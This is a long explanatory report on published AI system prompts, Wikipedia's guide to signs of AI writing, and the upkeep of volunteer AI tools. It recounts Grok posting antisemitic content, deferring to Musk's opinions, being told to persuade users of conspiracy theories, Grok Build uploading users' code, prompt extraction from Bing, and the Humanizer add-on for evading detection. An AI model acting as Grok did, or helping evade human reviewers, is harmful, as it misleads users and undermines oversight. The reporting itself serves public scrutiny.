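The archive also leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Because it excludes the API, it is little help to users of Alaexis's citation checker, which uses the API to reach Claude. They would need to read Alaexis's prompt instead.

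### Grok in February and May 2025

xAI initially published no archive, but it let Grok reveal its system prompt to users who asked. In February 2025 several people on X, Musk's social network, noticed an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's chief engineer, said a former OpenAI employee had added it without having "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, that Musk was not involved and that he was glad the prompts were open.

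This is the strongest example from either company of why publishing prompts is useful. The instruction was in plain language, users with no special skills found it, and the company removed it. In a post he later deleted, Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, which showed users that one person at xAI had been able to change a widely used chatbot's instructions alone.

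It happened again in May, when Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. On 16 May, xAI blamed an unauthorised change made to the prompt early on 14 May. According to The Decoder, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, review changes more strictly and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

This time users discovered the problem from Grok's replies. xAI restored and published the earlier prompt but did not publish the wording of the unauthorised change, so readers could not see what had gone wrong.

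Programmers on a discussion forum immediately noticed that outsiders couldn't verify the published prompts. One commented that there is "nothing that actually proves these are the (only) prompts being used", according to a copy of the thread on frontpage. Others were more positive, and one hoped the release would put pressure on OpenAI even though he thought it was fake.

### The wrong lines

Less than two months later, on 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and referred to itself as "MechaHitler". By then anyone could look up its instructions, and in *14 posts tagged "grok"* Willison quoted two of them as his best guess at the cause. Grok was supposed to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they were well substantiated.

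xAI then ran its own experiments, including ablations, in which engineers remove parts of a system to see whether a fault disappears. On 12 July it blamed three other lines:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post had said.

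According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to echo any hate speech already in a thread. Willison searched the repository's history for the lines and found that the published prompts had not included them. Because they were missing, his careful reading of the public text had led him to a plausible but apparently wrong explanation.

He thought the problem probably arose because somebody at xAI had to copy each new prompt to GitHub by hand. He urged the company to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

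Even the right lines of the prompt may not fully explain Grok's behaviour. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, pointed out that nobody can push other companies' models into Nazism with a small change to the system prompt. If he is right, the prompt set off the behaviour, but something in Grok's training made it possible. xAI's experiments are consistent with this, because they suggest only that Grok would have behaved better without the three lines, not that the lines would have had the same effect on Claude.

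Anyone with API access to a few models could test Bicking's claim by giving each model the same three lines and hostile threads. The published explanation is useful for such a test, even though it came after the damage.

Another fault that month had no known cause in the prompt. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts, and users could see the searches. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but had been made by xAI, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said.

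xAI fixed this by adding an instruction to base responses on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It published the change on GitHub. Someone who read only the new prompt could guess that Grok had been copying Musk's opinions, but would have found nothing in the old one to predict it.

### How current the Grok prompts are

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute still described xAI as regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. xAI's repository covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the Grok bot on X and a feature that explains posts. It also included text that xAI inserts before developers' API requests to Grok, a part of the system that Anthropic's archive leaves out.

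The published Grok prompts also had gaps. After the July incident, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was accidentally revealing the instructions for characters such as a therapist and a romantic anime girl. For another character, xAI had told the model to convince users that conspiracy theories were true. None of these characters is on the institute's list of the repository's November contents.

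The updates then seem to have stopped. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page probably from around May 2026, puts the last change six months earlier and rates the project "Inactive", though it also describes the repository as "actively updated". In roughly the same six months, Anthropic published a revised prompt for Haiku 4.5 and new ones for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems, which suggests he no longer counted xAI. It is unclear whether xAI resumed updating its repository later that year. If it did not, the repository is best read as a record of how Grok worked in 2025.

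GitHub also lets outsiders propose changes. The forum thread from May 2025 links to one early proposal, but nobody seems to have reported that xAI accepted it or any other. SourcePulse counted no new proposals in the 30 days before its snapshot. The repository's licence lets anyone reuse the prompts if they share the result on the same terms.

### Published code and a switch on the server

In July 2026 xAI, by then part of Musk's company SpaceX, went beyond publishing prompts and released the source code of its programming tool, Grok Build, about 840,000 lines. Security researchers had found that the tool uploaded users' entire code repositories to xAI's cloud storage, including passwords that the users had deleted. In one test the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, although the model needed only 192 kilobytes. Musk also promised to delete the uploaded data.

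The release let outsiders check Grok Build's prompts and code. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that the main prompt contains no instruction to keep it secret, but the prompts for the tool's sub-agents, which handle parts of a job, do contain one. The code for uploading to the cloud was still present but disabled.

xAI had stopped the uploads with a setting on its own servers, and in theory it could start them again without changing the program on anyone's computer. Reading the code can't show how that setting will stand next week, or whether xAI really deleted the data. The researchers had caught the uploads by testing the tool before its code was public, and later tests of the same kind confirmed that the uploads had stopped. Anyone who depends on the tool would need to keep repeating them.

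### How to check that a published prompt is in use

Asking a chatbot for its system prompt is the easiest way to get it, and the least reliable. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, refused to show its prompt because it had been instructed not to. Willison first treated this as a retreat from openness. He later added that it might be a display fault. He also noted that text another user had extracted might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model could have found by searching the web.

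An unusual detail in the published text provides a better test of whether Claude is using it. The Fable 5.1 prompt shows Claude how to avoid drawing copyrighted characters with a sample request for a birthday banner featuring a fast blue hedgehog. The sample reply identifies the character as Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison typed in the same request and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl.

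A model is very unlikely to choose that animal by chance, so this part of the published text was very probably in the running prompt. The model might also have learned the example in training, but the prompt is the simpler explanation. The test can't show that the rest of the text matches or that Anthropic hasn't added anything. It also works only with a distinctive line, because an instruction like "be concise" wouldn't produce output that could be traced to the prompt.

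An outsider could do a more thorough check by running the published prompt through the API and asking both that version and the chatbot the same few hundred questions. If the chatbot kept refusing requests that the API version accepted, she would suspect unpublished instructions. But replies vary from one run to the next, and the company may add tools, reminders or filters to only one of the services. The test could therefore detect a large difference, but it couldn't prove that the chatbot uses exactly the published prompt.

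Proving that a published prompt is the one in use would need the company's cooperation. The company could publish each prompt automatically as part of deploying it, as Willison suggested to xAI, and label every conversation with the prompt's version number. It could also attach a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt's text that changes if a single character does. Readers could then calculate the hash of the published prompt and check that the two match.

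A dishonest company could still display the right code and send the model something else. To rule that out, an independent auditor would have to check, on days the company doesn't choose, that the full input reaching the model contains the published text and nothing undeclared. Neither company appears to have arranged this. Even a confirmed match would cover only the instructions, so it wouldn't answer Bicking's objection about training.

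### Why companies keep prompts secret

Tech.co notes that AI companies usually guard the inner workings of their chatbots closely. They seldom defend this secrecy in public, so their reasons have to be inferred. One is commercial, since a competitor could copy a good prompt in seconds.

A copied prompt might not be very useful to a rival, though. Breunig describes a reviewer whose old instructions for making slides gave terrible results with Fable until he deleted a good part of them. If a prompt can work badly on a newer model from the same company, it will probably be even less useful on a rival's. Tool instructions may be more useful to copy because they show how a company has designed its product, but Anthropic doesn't publish them.

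Safety is a better reason for leaving some rules out of a public prompt. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5 tells Claude not to explain where the line is when it refuses a request for child-safety reasons, because explaining it "teaches how to reframe around it". Publishing some rules could likewise help people get around them. But Anthropic did publish this prompt, including fairly detailed child-safety rules, so it evidently thinks a company can describe a policy without revealing how it detects violations.

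System prompts are also difficult to keep secret. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, an article from May 2025, describes how people used carefully worded messages to extract the instructions for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, including one to keep its internal name, "Sydney", a secret. Leaked copies give determined users most of what they want to know, but ordinary users can't tell which copies are accurate. When a company publishes an official text, users at least know what it is prepared to be held to.

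### Prompts as evidence of neutrality

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires LLMs that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It also requires openness about ideological judgements, which vendors can provide by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents.

In December 2025, the White House budget office's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) required agencies to write compliance with the principles into new contracts for LLMs. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, model or data cards, and resources for users. Executive Gov's list also includes a way for users to give feedback. Neither list of basic requirements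 includes the system prompt, although agencies may ask for further information. The budget office advises them not to demand model weights.

An agency that received the prompt could easily spot an instruction like the one about Musk and Trump in February 2025. Reading the prompt would not have revealed that Grok tended to search for Musk's opinions, because no instruction seems to have caused this. To judge whether a model is neutral, the agency would also have to test its answers. The guidance does require a process for users to report outputs that break the principles.

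A vendor can also satisfy these rules by giving documents only to the buyer. Similarly, in the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report to regulators. An official may therefore be able to read a prompt that the chatbot's users can't.

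## Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing: publication and evasion

Volunteers on English Wikipedia published a long list of signs of AI-written text. In January 2026, a developer turned the list into an add-on that helps Claude avoid them. By contrast, Anthropic's prompt instructs Claude not to explain where its child-safety line is, because an explanation would help people get around it.

### What the guide is for

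Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing helps editors recognize text that people have pasted from a chatbot without saying so. WikiProject AI Cleanup, the volunteer group that Lebleu co-founded, maintains it. The page isn't policy, and the wider community hasn't reviewed it. Most editors can change it, but administrators have blocked edits from unregistered users and brand-new accounts until September 2027.

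According to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview with Lebleu, the project began in December 2023, when several editors noticed that strange articles shared phrases such as "stands as a testament". The volunteers also look at behaviour, and are suspicious of anyone who posts five articles of several thousand words each in five minutes, whatever the prose is like.

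Volunteers use a sign as a reason to look closer. According to 林, the project advises them to pick out suspicious sentences and check whether their sources support them, then look at the same person's other recent additions. Volunteers should talk to that person first, and they can take cases they can't finish to a public noticeboard. If someone posts chatbot text in a discussion, Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide recommends asking them to make the argument in their own words.

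### Why most signs don't justify deletion

The rule that lets administrators quickly delete "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" covers only the most objective signs. Neither a high score from an AI detector nor a paragraph full of "pivotal" and "vibrant" counts. Chatbots learned to use such words from human writing, including Wikipedia, so some people write that way too.

Many people are also bad at telling AI text from human text. A 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, which the volunteers cite, found that people who seldom used LLMs did only slightly better than chance. The study's experts recognised 90% of AI texts and mislabelled 3.3% of human texts as AI.

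Even an expert isn't accurate enough to justify deleting passages on sight. If only 20 of 1,000 new passages were AI-written, an expert would catch 18 of them but wrongly accuse about 32 human writers.

False accusations can drive newcomers away, so the volunteers also list clues that don't work, such as perfect grammar and formal prose. Because the list is public, an editor accused of using AI on those grounds can point to it.

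### The Humanizer add-on

Siqi Chen, a software developer, made Humanizer by feeding the volunteers' list to Claude, according to *This plugin uses Wikipedia's AI-spotting guide* (Roth, 2026), which followed up a report by Ars Technica. The add-on is a set of written instructions for Claude Code, meant to make AI text sound as if a person wrote it while keeping the meaning.

Ecosyste.ms (2026), a catalogue of public software, shows that Chen created the project on 18 January and made his last change of the day 29 minutes later. The project had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. By late August it had about 72,000, according to Claude Marketplaces' *Humanizer* (2026). Another AI agent, Hermes, now includes a version of it by default.

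Those figures show a lot of interest in natural-sounding AI text, but they don't measure how many people use the add-on to get text into Wikipedia. Most people probably use it for emails and reports. Running a Wikipedia article through it would usually break the March 2026 policy against LLM rewriting, however human the result sounded.

For Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026), a reporter had Claude write about 50 words on AI and ran them through Humanizer. The add-on listed the em dashes among its corrections but left them in. The reporter thought the result still sounded unnatural, and the detector GPTZero rated it 100% AI-written. This January test of one short passage is weak evidence about the version people were using by August, because Chen had revised the instructions by then.

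### How the signs have changed

In October 2025 the guide still included em dashes as a current sign, as a passage in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) shows. A year later the volunteers had moved them to a section of "historical indicators". The lists of overused words have changed even more:

| Period | Typical model | Entries on the word list | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
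| 2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4 | 19 | delve, tapestry, testament |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o | 12 | fostering, showcasing, vibrant |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | GPT-5 | 4, plus phrases about media coverage | enhance, highlighting |
| Since mid-2026 | GPT-6 | 13 | dependable, quietly, steady |

None of the four words on the GPT-5 list is on the GPT-6 list. New models are a better explanation for this than Humanizer, because "delve" had already become rare in 2025, before the add-on existed. Chen's instructions, which Claude Marketplaces reproduces, start with habits of structure because "Word habits change with every model release".

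AI companies also remove signs of AI writing on purpose. OpenAI tried to reduce em dashes in GPT-5.1, and Anthropic told Claude to avoid "genuinely". These changes affect the text a chatbot produces for all its users, including people who have never heard of the guide.

Tech Brew suggested in January that if every chatbot avoided the same words and constructions, the avoidance could become a giveaway. By October the volunteers thought this had happened with punctuation. According to the guide, the newest models avoid em dashes so strictly that they use little except commas and full stops. The newest signs are the most useful to patrollers but have the least evidence. Someone has marked part of the punctuation claim "citation needed", and the GPT-6 word list cites only one review of a single model.

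### Whether evaders read the criteria

The objection to publishing the guide holds only if people who want to get AI text past editors read the criteria, can satisfy them without improving the text, and would have been stopped by secrecy.

Chen obviously read the guide, and people who install his add-on benefit from it without reading it themselves. But much of the AI text that volunteers catch comes from people who have neither read the guide nor installed the add-on. As of October 2026, the most common signs in new text included disclaimers about which sources were available and Markdown, a formatting code that chatbots use but Wikipedia doesn't. Anyone who had skimmed the guide would have deleted these.

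That list describes only the AI text that editors noticed, so if Humanizer worked perfectly, its output would never appear there.

None of the accounts of Humanizer gives a count of evasion on Wikipedia from before and after its release, so it isn't known whether evasion rose after January 2026. TechRadar's *AI vocabulary is creeping into research written under human names* reported in September that rewritten machine text was entering the scientific record and becoming harder to detect. That makes the worry about Wikipedia reasonable, though the report was about journals.

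Editors could look for an increase by taking random samples of new articles from before and after January and checking the citations in every article, whatever its prose was like. If the number of bad citations in articles with no signs of AI writing had grown, possible causes would include evasion and better models, whose text may have fewer signs without anyone trying to hide them.

### Surface signs and false citations

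Suppose a chatbot writes "The bridge opened in 1932 and stands as a testament to the nation's enduring spirit" and cites a newspaper story about a different bridge. Somebody then removes the signs of AI writing, which leaves "The bridge opened in 1932."

The shorter sentence is better, and Wikipedia's neutrality policy forbids the kind of praise that was removed. The second premise is therefore partly wrong, because some signs are faults in themselves and removing them improves the text. But the footnote still leads to the wrong bridge, and a volunteer who would have noticed "testament" now has less reason to check the footnote. The volunteers ask people not to treat the signs as the problem to fix because that "could just make detection harder".

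This can happen without anyone intending it. Humanizer's instructions forbid dropping a fact, figure or citation without cause. That rule is sensible for an editing tool, but it also means that a false citation will normally survive the rewrite, because the add-on is meant to change the style.

A check on whether the source supports the claim is much harder to satisfy in this way, even for a writer who knows the criterion in advance. To pass it honestly, the writer has to find a story about the right bridge, correct the date or delete the sentence, and any of these makes the article more accurate. Smoother prose won't make a newspaper story about one bridge support a claim about another, though software such as Alaexis's citation checker can still make mistakes.

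The volunteers also publish a criterion that depends on the editor instead of the text. If a web address looks invented, they suggest asking the editor how it got there. An editor who made an ordinary mistake can usually supply the right link or quote the passage she used, but one who never opened the source would have to find a real one, which is what the volunteers want editors to do anyway.

### What secrecy could have prevented

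Keeping the guide private would probably have slowed Chen down. The volunteers had identified patterns in thousands of examples, and he could give Claude the results for free. That is a real drawback of publication, and the volunteers had no say in how he used their work.

Secrecy probably would not have stopped tools like his. Chatbot text is easy to find, and researchers and newspapers had published their own lists of overused words by the end of 2025. Tech Brew notes that Grammarly, Quillbot and others sell similar tools. The guide would also have been very hard to keep secret, because it is useful only if a large and changing group of volunteers can read it.

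Hiding the criteria doesn't stop people from changing their writing to avoid being flagged, either. Pal (2026), in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, reports that human writers are changing their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation because polished prose can look like AI. Commercial detectors generally don't show which words triggered a flag, so writers guess. With a public list, they can at least see that good grammar isn't on it.

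The third premise therefore seems the weakest. Secrecy might have helped the volunteers for a few months, but new patrollers would have had to learn the signs by trial and error, and their errors would have hurt newcomers. Humanizer's instructions are public too, so volunteers can read them to see which signs are likely to become less common.

### Hidden edit filters

English Wikipedia does keep some criteria private, including some of its edit filters. An edit filter is a rule that the software applies to each edit before saving it. It can record the edit, tag it, warn the editor or block the change. The original plan was to hide every filter. Editors objected, and the guideline they drafted allows hiding "only where necessary", such as when a long-term abuser could read the rule and work around it.

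Secrecy makes more sense for an edit filter than for the guide. A filter may be aimed at one persistent person, and few other editors need to know its rules. Because it works automatically, that person could adjust an edit until it passed if the rules were public. The guide is aimed at thousands of strangers, and the human volunteers who apply it need to be able to read it.

Turning the guide into hidden filters would also work poorly in practice. *Edit Filters as part of Wikipedia's socio-technical infrastructure*, a thesis chapter, lists advice against using filters to catch trivial style errors and a warning that editing slows as filters accumulate. Filters could look for a few unmistakable traces of chatbot output, but they couldn't check a newspaper story.

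Hidden filters also reduce accountability. Most editors can't see a private filter's code or log, so they can't count its false alarms. Italian patrollers got "ha" removed from ORES's list of informal words because they could collect the model's mistakes on a public page. If a private filter had contained the same error, they would have had only the complaints of people it had stopped, many of whom would have left instead of complaining. Filter managers have sometimes hidden rules against ordinary vandalism, despite a consensus that these should be public. They usually published them eventually.

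As a compromise, English Wikipedia lets some trusted editors who aren't administrators read the private filters and their logs, but not change them. Volunteers approved this role, called edit filter helper, by roughly four to one in a discussion archived in *Edit filter noticeboard/Archive 3*. According to a 2024 copy of Wikipedia's edit filter helper policy, there were 23 helpers. That is enough to catch a bad rule if they look for one, but a newcomer whose edit it blocks still has to ask someone else whether the rule was fair.

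## Who keeps community AI tools working, and what it costs

Volunteers can update Wikipedia's guide to AI writing by editing a page. A tool like Alaexis's citation checker also needs a server, a model and somebody who notices when either stops working. Kranen, a programmer who has contributed to Wikimedia's projects for 21 years, says there are over 4,000 tools for those projects, including ones that don't use AI, and that many are unmaintained or broken.

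His own tool, Depictor, was heading that way. He made it in 2021 to help people add "depicts" statements to files on Commons, and they have made almost three million edits with it. It relied on an old version of the programming framework Vue, for which support ended in 2023. Kranen tried several times to upgrade the code but never finished. In *I had an AI identity crisis at a hackathon*, Kranen (2026) describes how he and another Wikimedian completed the upgrade in two days that spring with the help of AI. They also replaced other outdated parts and fixed a few bugs.

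He now argues that every Wikimedian should become a toolmaker, because coding assistants let people who can't program build software. But he worries about many new tools that nobody maintains, and suggests that the community expect more of its tools and remove dead ones sooner.

### The end of Community Tech

Some popular tools had paid maintainers. Starting in 2015, the Foundation's Community Tech team took requests from a public wishlist. The first round led to CopyPatrol, which looks for copyright violations, and IABot, which repairs dead links by adding archived copies.

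On 20 May 2026 the Foundation announced that it was disbanding the team and cutting the jobs of five engineers and one manager. Its stated reason, quoted in *Community Tech development team disbanded* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), was "frequent bottlenecks and delays" when one central team had to coordinate with the others. It said several teams would now share responsibility for the wishes, with the same funding.

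Suman Cherukuwada, the Foundation's deputy chief of product and technology, called this a model of proven success. *Community Tech team is disbanded, controversy erupts* (Mitchsavl, Datta and HaeB, 2026) found little evidence of that success. Since 2024, other teams had worked on 21 wishes, often with Community Tech doing much of the programming. Single teams had taken on only seven wishes, and most of those were small bug fixes.

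More than 1,000 editors signed a petition in support of Wiki Workers United, a union that Foundation staff were forming, and said they were willing to stop editing if the union asked. Some editors accused the Foundation of union-busting, because several members of the team belonged to the union. The Foundation denied any connection, and the union said it didn't know the Foundation's motive. Heise's *Unionization at Wikimedia* puts the Foundation's reserves at almost $300 million, so a shortage of money doesn't seem to explain the decision.

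Three of the six people found other jobs at the Foundation and three left. A month after the announcement, Cherukuwada had listed the team's tools but had not said who would maintain each one. A former employee told The Verge (*Wikipedia editors protest wikimedia layoffs strike*, 2026) that several engineers understood parts of the software that nobody else did. Wiki Project Med, an independent group, offered to pay for work on some of the wishes. Cherukuwada asked volunteers to judge the new arrangement by the wishes it fulfils in the coming months. Barkeep49 (2026), in *Putting the Wish into the Wishlist*, thought June was too early to make that judgment.

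### When ClueBot NG went down

ClueBot NG, a bot that finds and reverts vandalism on English Wikipedia, stopped working four times in 2011. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used the outages to measure what the bot contributed. Without it, bad edits stayed up almost twice as long. Editors and other programs reverted a smaller share of edits during the outages, but eventually reverted the ones they had missed.

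This is reassuring about vandalism, which any reader can see. If a citation checker failed, people would be less likely to find and fix the bad citations later, because a footnote that doesn't support its sentence looks like any other footnote.

ClueBot NG depends on very few people. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* page lists two operators and six programming languages, so anyone taking over would have a lot to learn.

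### Taking over an abandoned tool

Many volunteer tools run on Toolforge, a free hosting service provided by the Foundation. Toolforge accepts only open-source tools, and Wikitech's *Help:Toolforge/Right to fork policy* guarantees that other developers may copy a tool and continue it. But a copy starts without the original's web address, accounts or wiki-granted bot permissions.

Wikitech's *Help:Toolforge/Abandoned tool policy* therefore lets a volunteer take over the original tool. She can apply if it has been down for 14 days or its maintainers have been inactive on every Wikimedia project for 28 days. She must notify the maintainers, who then have 14 days to object. To remove them from the tool, she must also keep it working for 90 days, find a second active maintainer, publish the code, write basic installation instructions and allow another 30 days for objections.

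A committee of volunteers reviews the requests. Before it gives a newcomer access, somebody should delete the passwords and secret codes that let the tool act through other people's accounts. This protects users, but the new maintainer gets the program without those credentials. For an AI tool, she would probably also need an account with a model company and a way to pay.

A maintainer who leaves can also shut down their tools. An editor called Fastily left Wikipedia after a recall petition, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Adoption request for ftools* records that the tools were off, the bots had stopped and the code on GitHub was frozen. Anyone could still read the code, but that didn't keep the tools running. The editor who asked to adopt them worried that the Foundation might delete them first.

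Sometimes the code isn't legally reusable, despite Toolforge's rule. Around the end of 2022, ACN wrote on a Wikimedia mailing list that developers investigating a dead tool often find it marked "All Rights Reserved", and called this a recurring problem. The tool then stays dead until somebody rewrites it, often years later. Even with a licence and a login, a new maintainer has to understand the program, and the developer Lucas Werkmeister pointed out in a Wikimedia Phabricator discussion that the adoption policy doesn't help with that.

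The policy also covers only Toolforge. The proxy that fetches sources for Alaexis's citation checker runs elsewhere, and Toolforge's rules would prohibit it anyway. If Alaexis left, another editor could copy the script from its wiki page in a minute, but would have to set up a new proxy and persuade the Foundation to let the script contact it.

### The recurring jobs

An AI tool needs the same repairs as other software, plus several that come from the model and the test set.

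| Job | When it comes up | Skill it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a retired model | A company announces a shutdown date | Some programming, and the habit of reading announcements |
| Rerunning the benchmark | Someone changes the prompt or the model | Running a script, then judging the changed answers in the tool's language |
| Relabelling examples | The community changes a rule | Experience as an editor |
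| Repairing source fetching | Websites change their layout or block the tool | Web programming |
| Answering complaints | The tool flags something wrongly | Patience, and knowing whether to blame the prompt, the source text or the model |
| Looking after keys and privacy | A key leaks, or the tool starts recording its use | Basic security, and the community's trust |

Few volunteers can do all of these, so a tool really needs at least one programmer and one experienced editor.

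In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) used public code on GitHub to study how developers replace retired models. An estimated 82% of replacements came after the company had shut the model down, and the median replacement came 39 days after the shutdown. The changes were usually very small. In applications that only send a prompt to a model, developers typically added six lines.

The length of the notice seems to matter a lot. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days, and 89% of the changes away from its models were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing one of its developer services, and only 13% were late. However, moving off that service meant rewriting code, which may have made people plan ahead. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Kim could count only developers who eventually made the change, so the figures leave out tools whose developers had already left.

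A late repair is worse if nobody can tell the tool has failed. In about 8% of the genuine cases, the program hid the error. One dog-breed identification app answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A citation checker with the same fault might label every footnote "supported", and editors would have little reason to complain.

### The same prompt on a newer model

A tool's behaviour can also change even if its prompt doesn't. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), companies sometimes alter a model or its safety rules without changing the address that programs use to reach it. The tool may then become less accurate, refuse requests it used to accept or produce output that the rest of the program can't read.

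More often, maintainers switch to a new version on purpose and expect it to do at least as well. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested this on a task similar to citation checking. A model graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with people's. They kept the same two prompts and changed only the model. One prompt asked for a grade directly. The other had the model assess how well the passage answered a list of questions, and the program worked out the grade from those assessments.

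| Change of model | Prompt | Exact agreement with people before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Direct grade | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | List of questions | 39.0% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | List of questions | 47.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | List of questions | 15.2% | 56.4% |

The table covers one of the study's two sets of queries, and results on the other set changed in the same directions. The same upgrade made one prompt much worse and the other somewhat better, so a maintainer can't rely on results that someone else got with a different prompt. When newer models made mistakes, it was often because they applied the criteria too strictly, as gpt-oss-20B did with Alaexis's prompt.

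An average score can also hide many changes on individual items. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave 900 test items to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each, to tell real changes from chance. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4. It was reliably better on 11.3% of the items and reliably worse on 8.3%.

The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on that test. Almost all of the drop disappeared when the researchers ignored small differences in formatting. A reader might overlook these differences, but a program that expects strict JSON can fail because of one misplaced character.

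A maintainer should look at individual answers as well as the score. If a new model raises the score on a 100-example benchmark from 80% to 82%, it may have fixed ten answers and broken eight, and those eight could all involve citations to books or all be in one language.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends staying on one exact version of a model where the company allows it, and rerunning the tests after even a minor update. Staying on one version helps only until the company retires it, but preparation makes the move to a new model faster. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), the company Tursio reports that its first move took a couple of months, and that a set of tests and a written procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

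### A budget for 40,000 checks a month

Johnson's estimate of about 40,000 checkable edits a month on English Wikipedia comes to about 480,000 checks a year. Suppose each check sends the model 4,000 tokens (800 for the system prompt, 200 for the claim and its paragraph, and 3,000 for the source) and the model replies with 200.

In June 2026 WaveSpeed, which hosts models, listed the open-weight Qwen3.6 27B at $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.60 per million output tokens, before a 10% discount. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, also sells a larger model, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, without releasing its weights. OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, listed that model in April at $1.30 for input and $7.80 for output.

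| Yearly cost | Qwen3.6 27B (open-weight) | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 1.92 billion tokens | $1,152 | $2,496 |
| Output, 96 million tokens | $346 | $749 |
| Total | $1,498 | $3,245 |
| Total with 1,500 extra tokens of reasoning per check | $4,090 | $8,861 |

The last row matters because many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies charge for that text as output. A maintainer who leaves reasoning on by accident could nearly triple the bill.

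The labour figures below are guesses, and another maintainer might reasonably halve or double any of them. The figure for complaints assumes that the tool produces about 7,000 flags a month, as it would at the accuracy Alaexis reported, and that 1% of flags lead to a complaint.

| Job | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing models | Two a year, 20 hours each | 40 |
| Rerunning the benchmark | Once a month, 4 hours to read the changed answers | 48 |
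| Relabelling | 200 examples, two editors, 6 minutes each | 40 |
| Repairing source fetching | 2 hours a week | 104 |
| Answering complaints | 70 a month, 10 minutes each | 140 |
| Keys and privacy | 4 hours a month | 48 |
| Total | | 420 |

At $50 an hour, the labour would cost $21,000, or roughly nine-tenths of the budget without the extra reasoning. Even half the hours would cost more than the closed model with reasoning turned on. Unpaid volunteers would still have to find eight hours a week. The budget excludes the server that downloads the sources and the work of building the tool.

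Testing costs little by comparison, though a maintainer spends hours reading the results. Running 200 examples once costs about 62 cents on the open model and $1.35 on the closed one. Repeating each example 50 times, as Xu and Wu did, would cost about $31 or $68.

A small tool still takes labour to maintain. At 30 checks a day, about what Alaexis's proxy received in early February 2026, the open model would cost $34 a year. There would be far fewer complaints, but companies would retire models and newspapers would redesign their sites just as often.

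### What Lift Wing's open models change

In 2026 the Foundation put two open-weight models on Lift Wing, its hosting system, for volunteers to try. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q1 FY2026-27 Milestone 1*, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.6-27B were available through a public programming interface, with instructions for beginners, in time for the Wikimania conference.

The larger one is the open model in the budget, so a volunteer tool that used it could avoid the $1,498 bill and would not need an account at an AI company. That would remove two of the reasons tools stop working when their makers leave. No company can withdraw weights that the Foundation has already downloaded. The Foundation could still stop hosting a model, but volunteers could see the plan on its public tracker and argue about it.

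Lift Wing supplies only the model. Web search was outside the scope of this first version, so a citation checker would still have to fetch the sources itself. The Foundation also limits how many requests each user can send. Forty thousand checks a month averages a little under one a minute, which isn't much for a server, but a maintainer would need to confirm that the limit allows for busy hours.

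For the 27B model, staff planned a cautious limit of 32,768 tokens per request, although the model can handle about 262,000. A check like the one in the budget fits easily within that limit, but the long report on Boko Haram that Alaexis's script failed on probably would not.

Hosting moves much of the upkeep to the Foundation's staff. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Host Qwen 3.6-27B as an inference service* lists 31 code changes by five people. In June the model's software wouldn't build because one of its components still tried to download files from a server that the Foundation had switched off on 17 June. An engineer tried five workarounds, and none worked. After the team updated the component, the model still wouldn't start because a program it needed to use the graphics chips was missing. A volunteer could hardly have done this work alone in a weekend, even with the right hardware.

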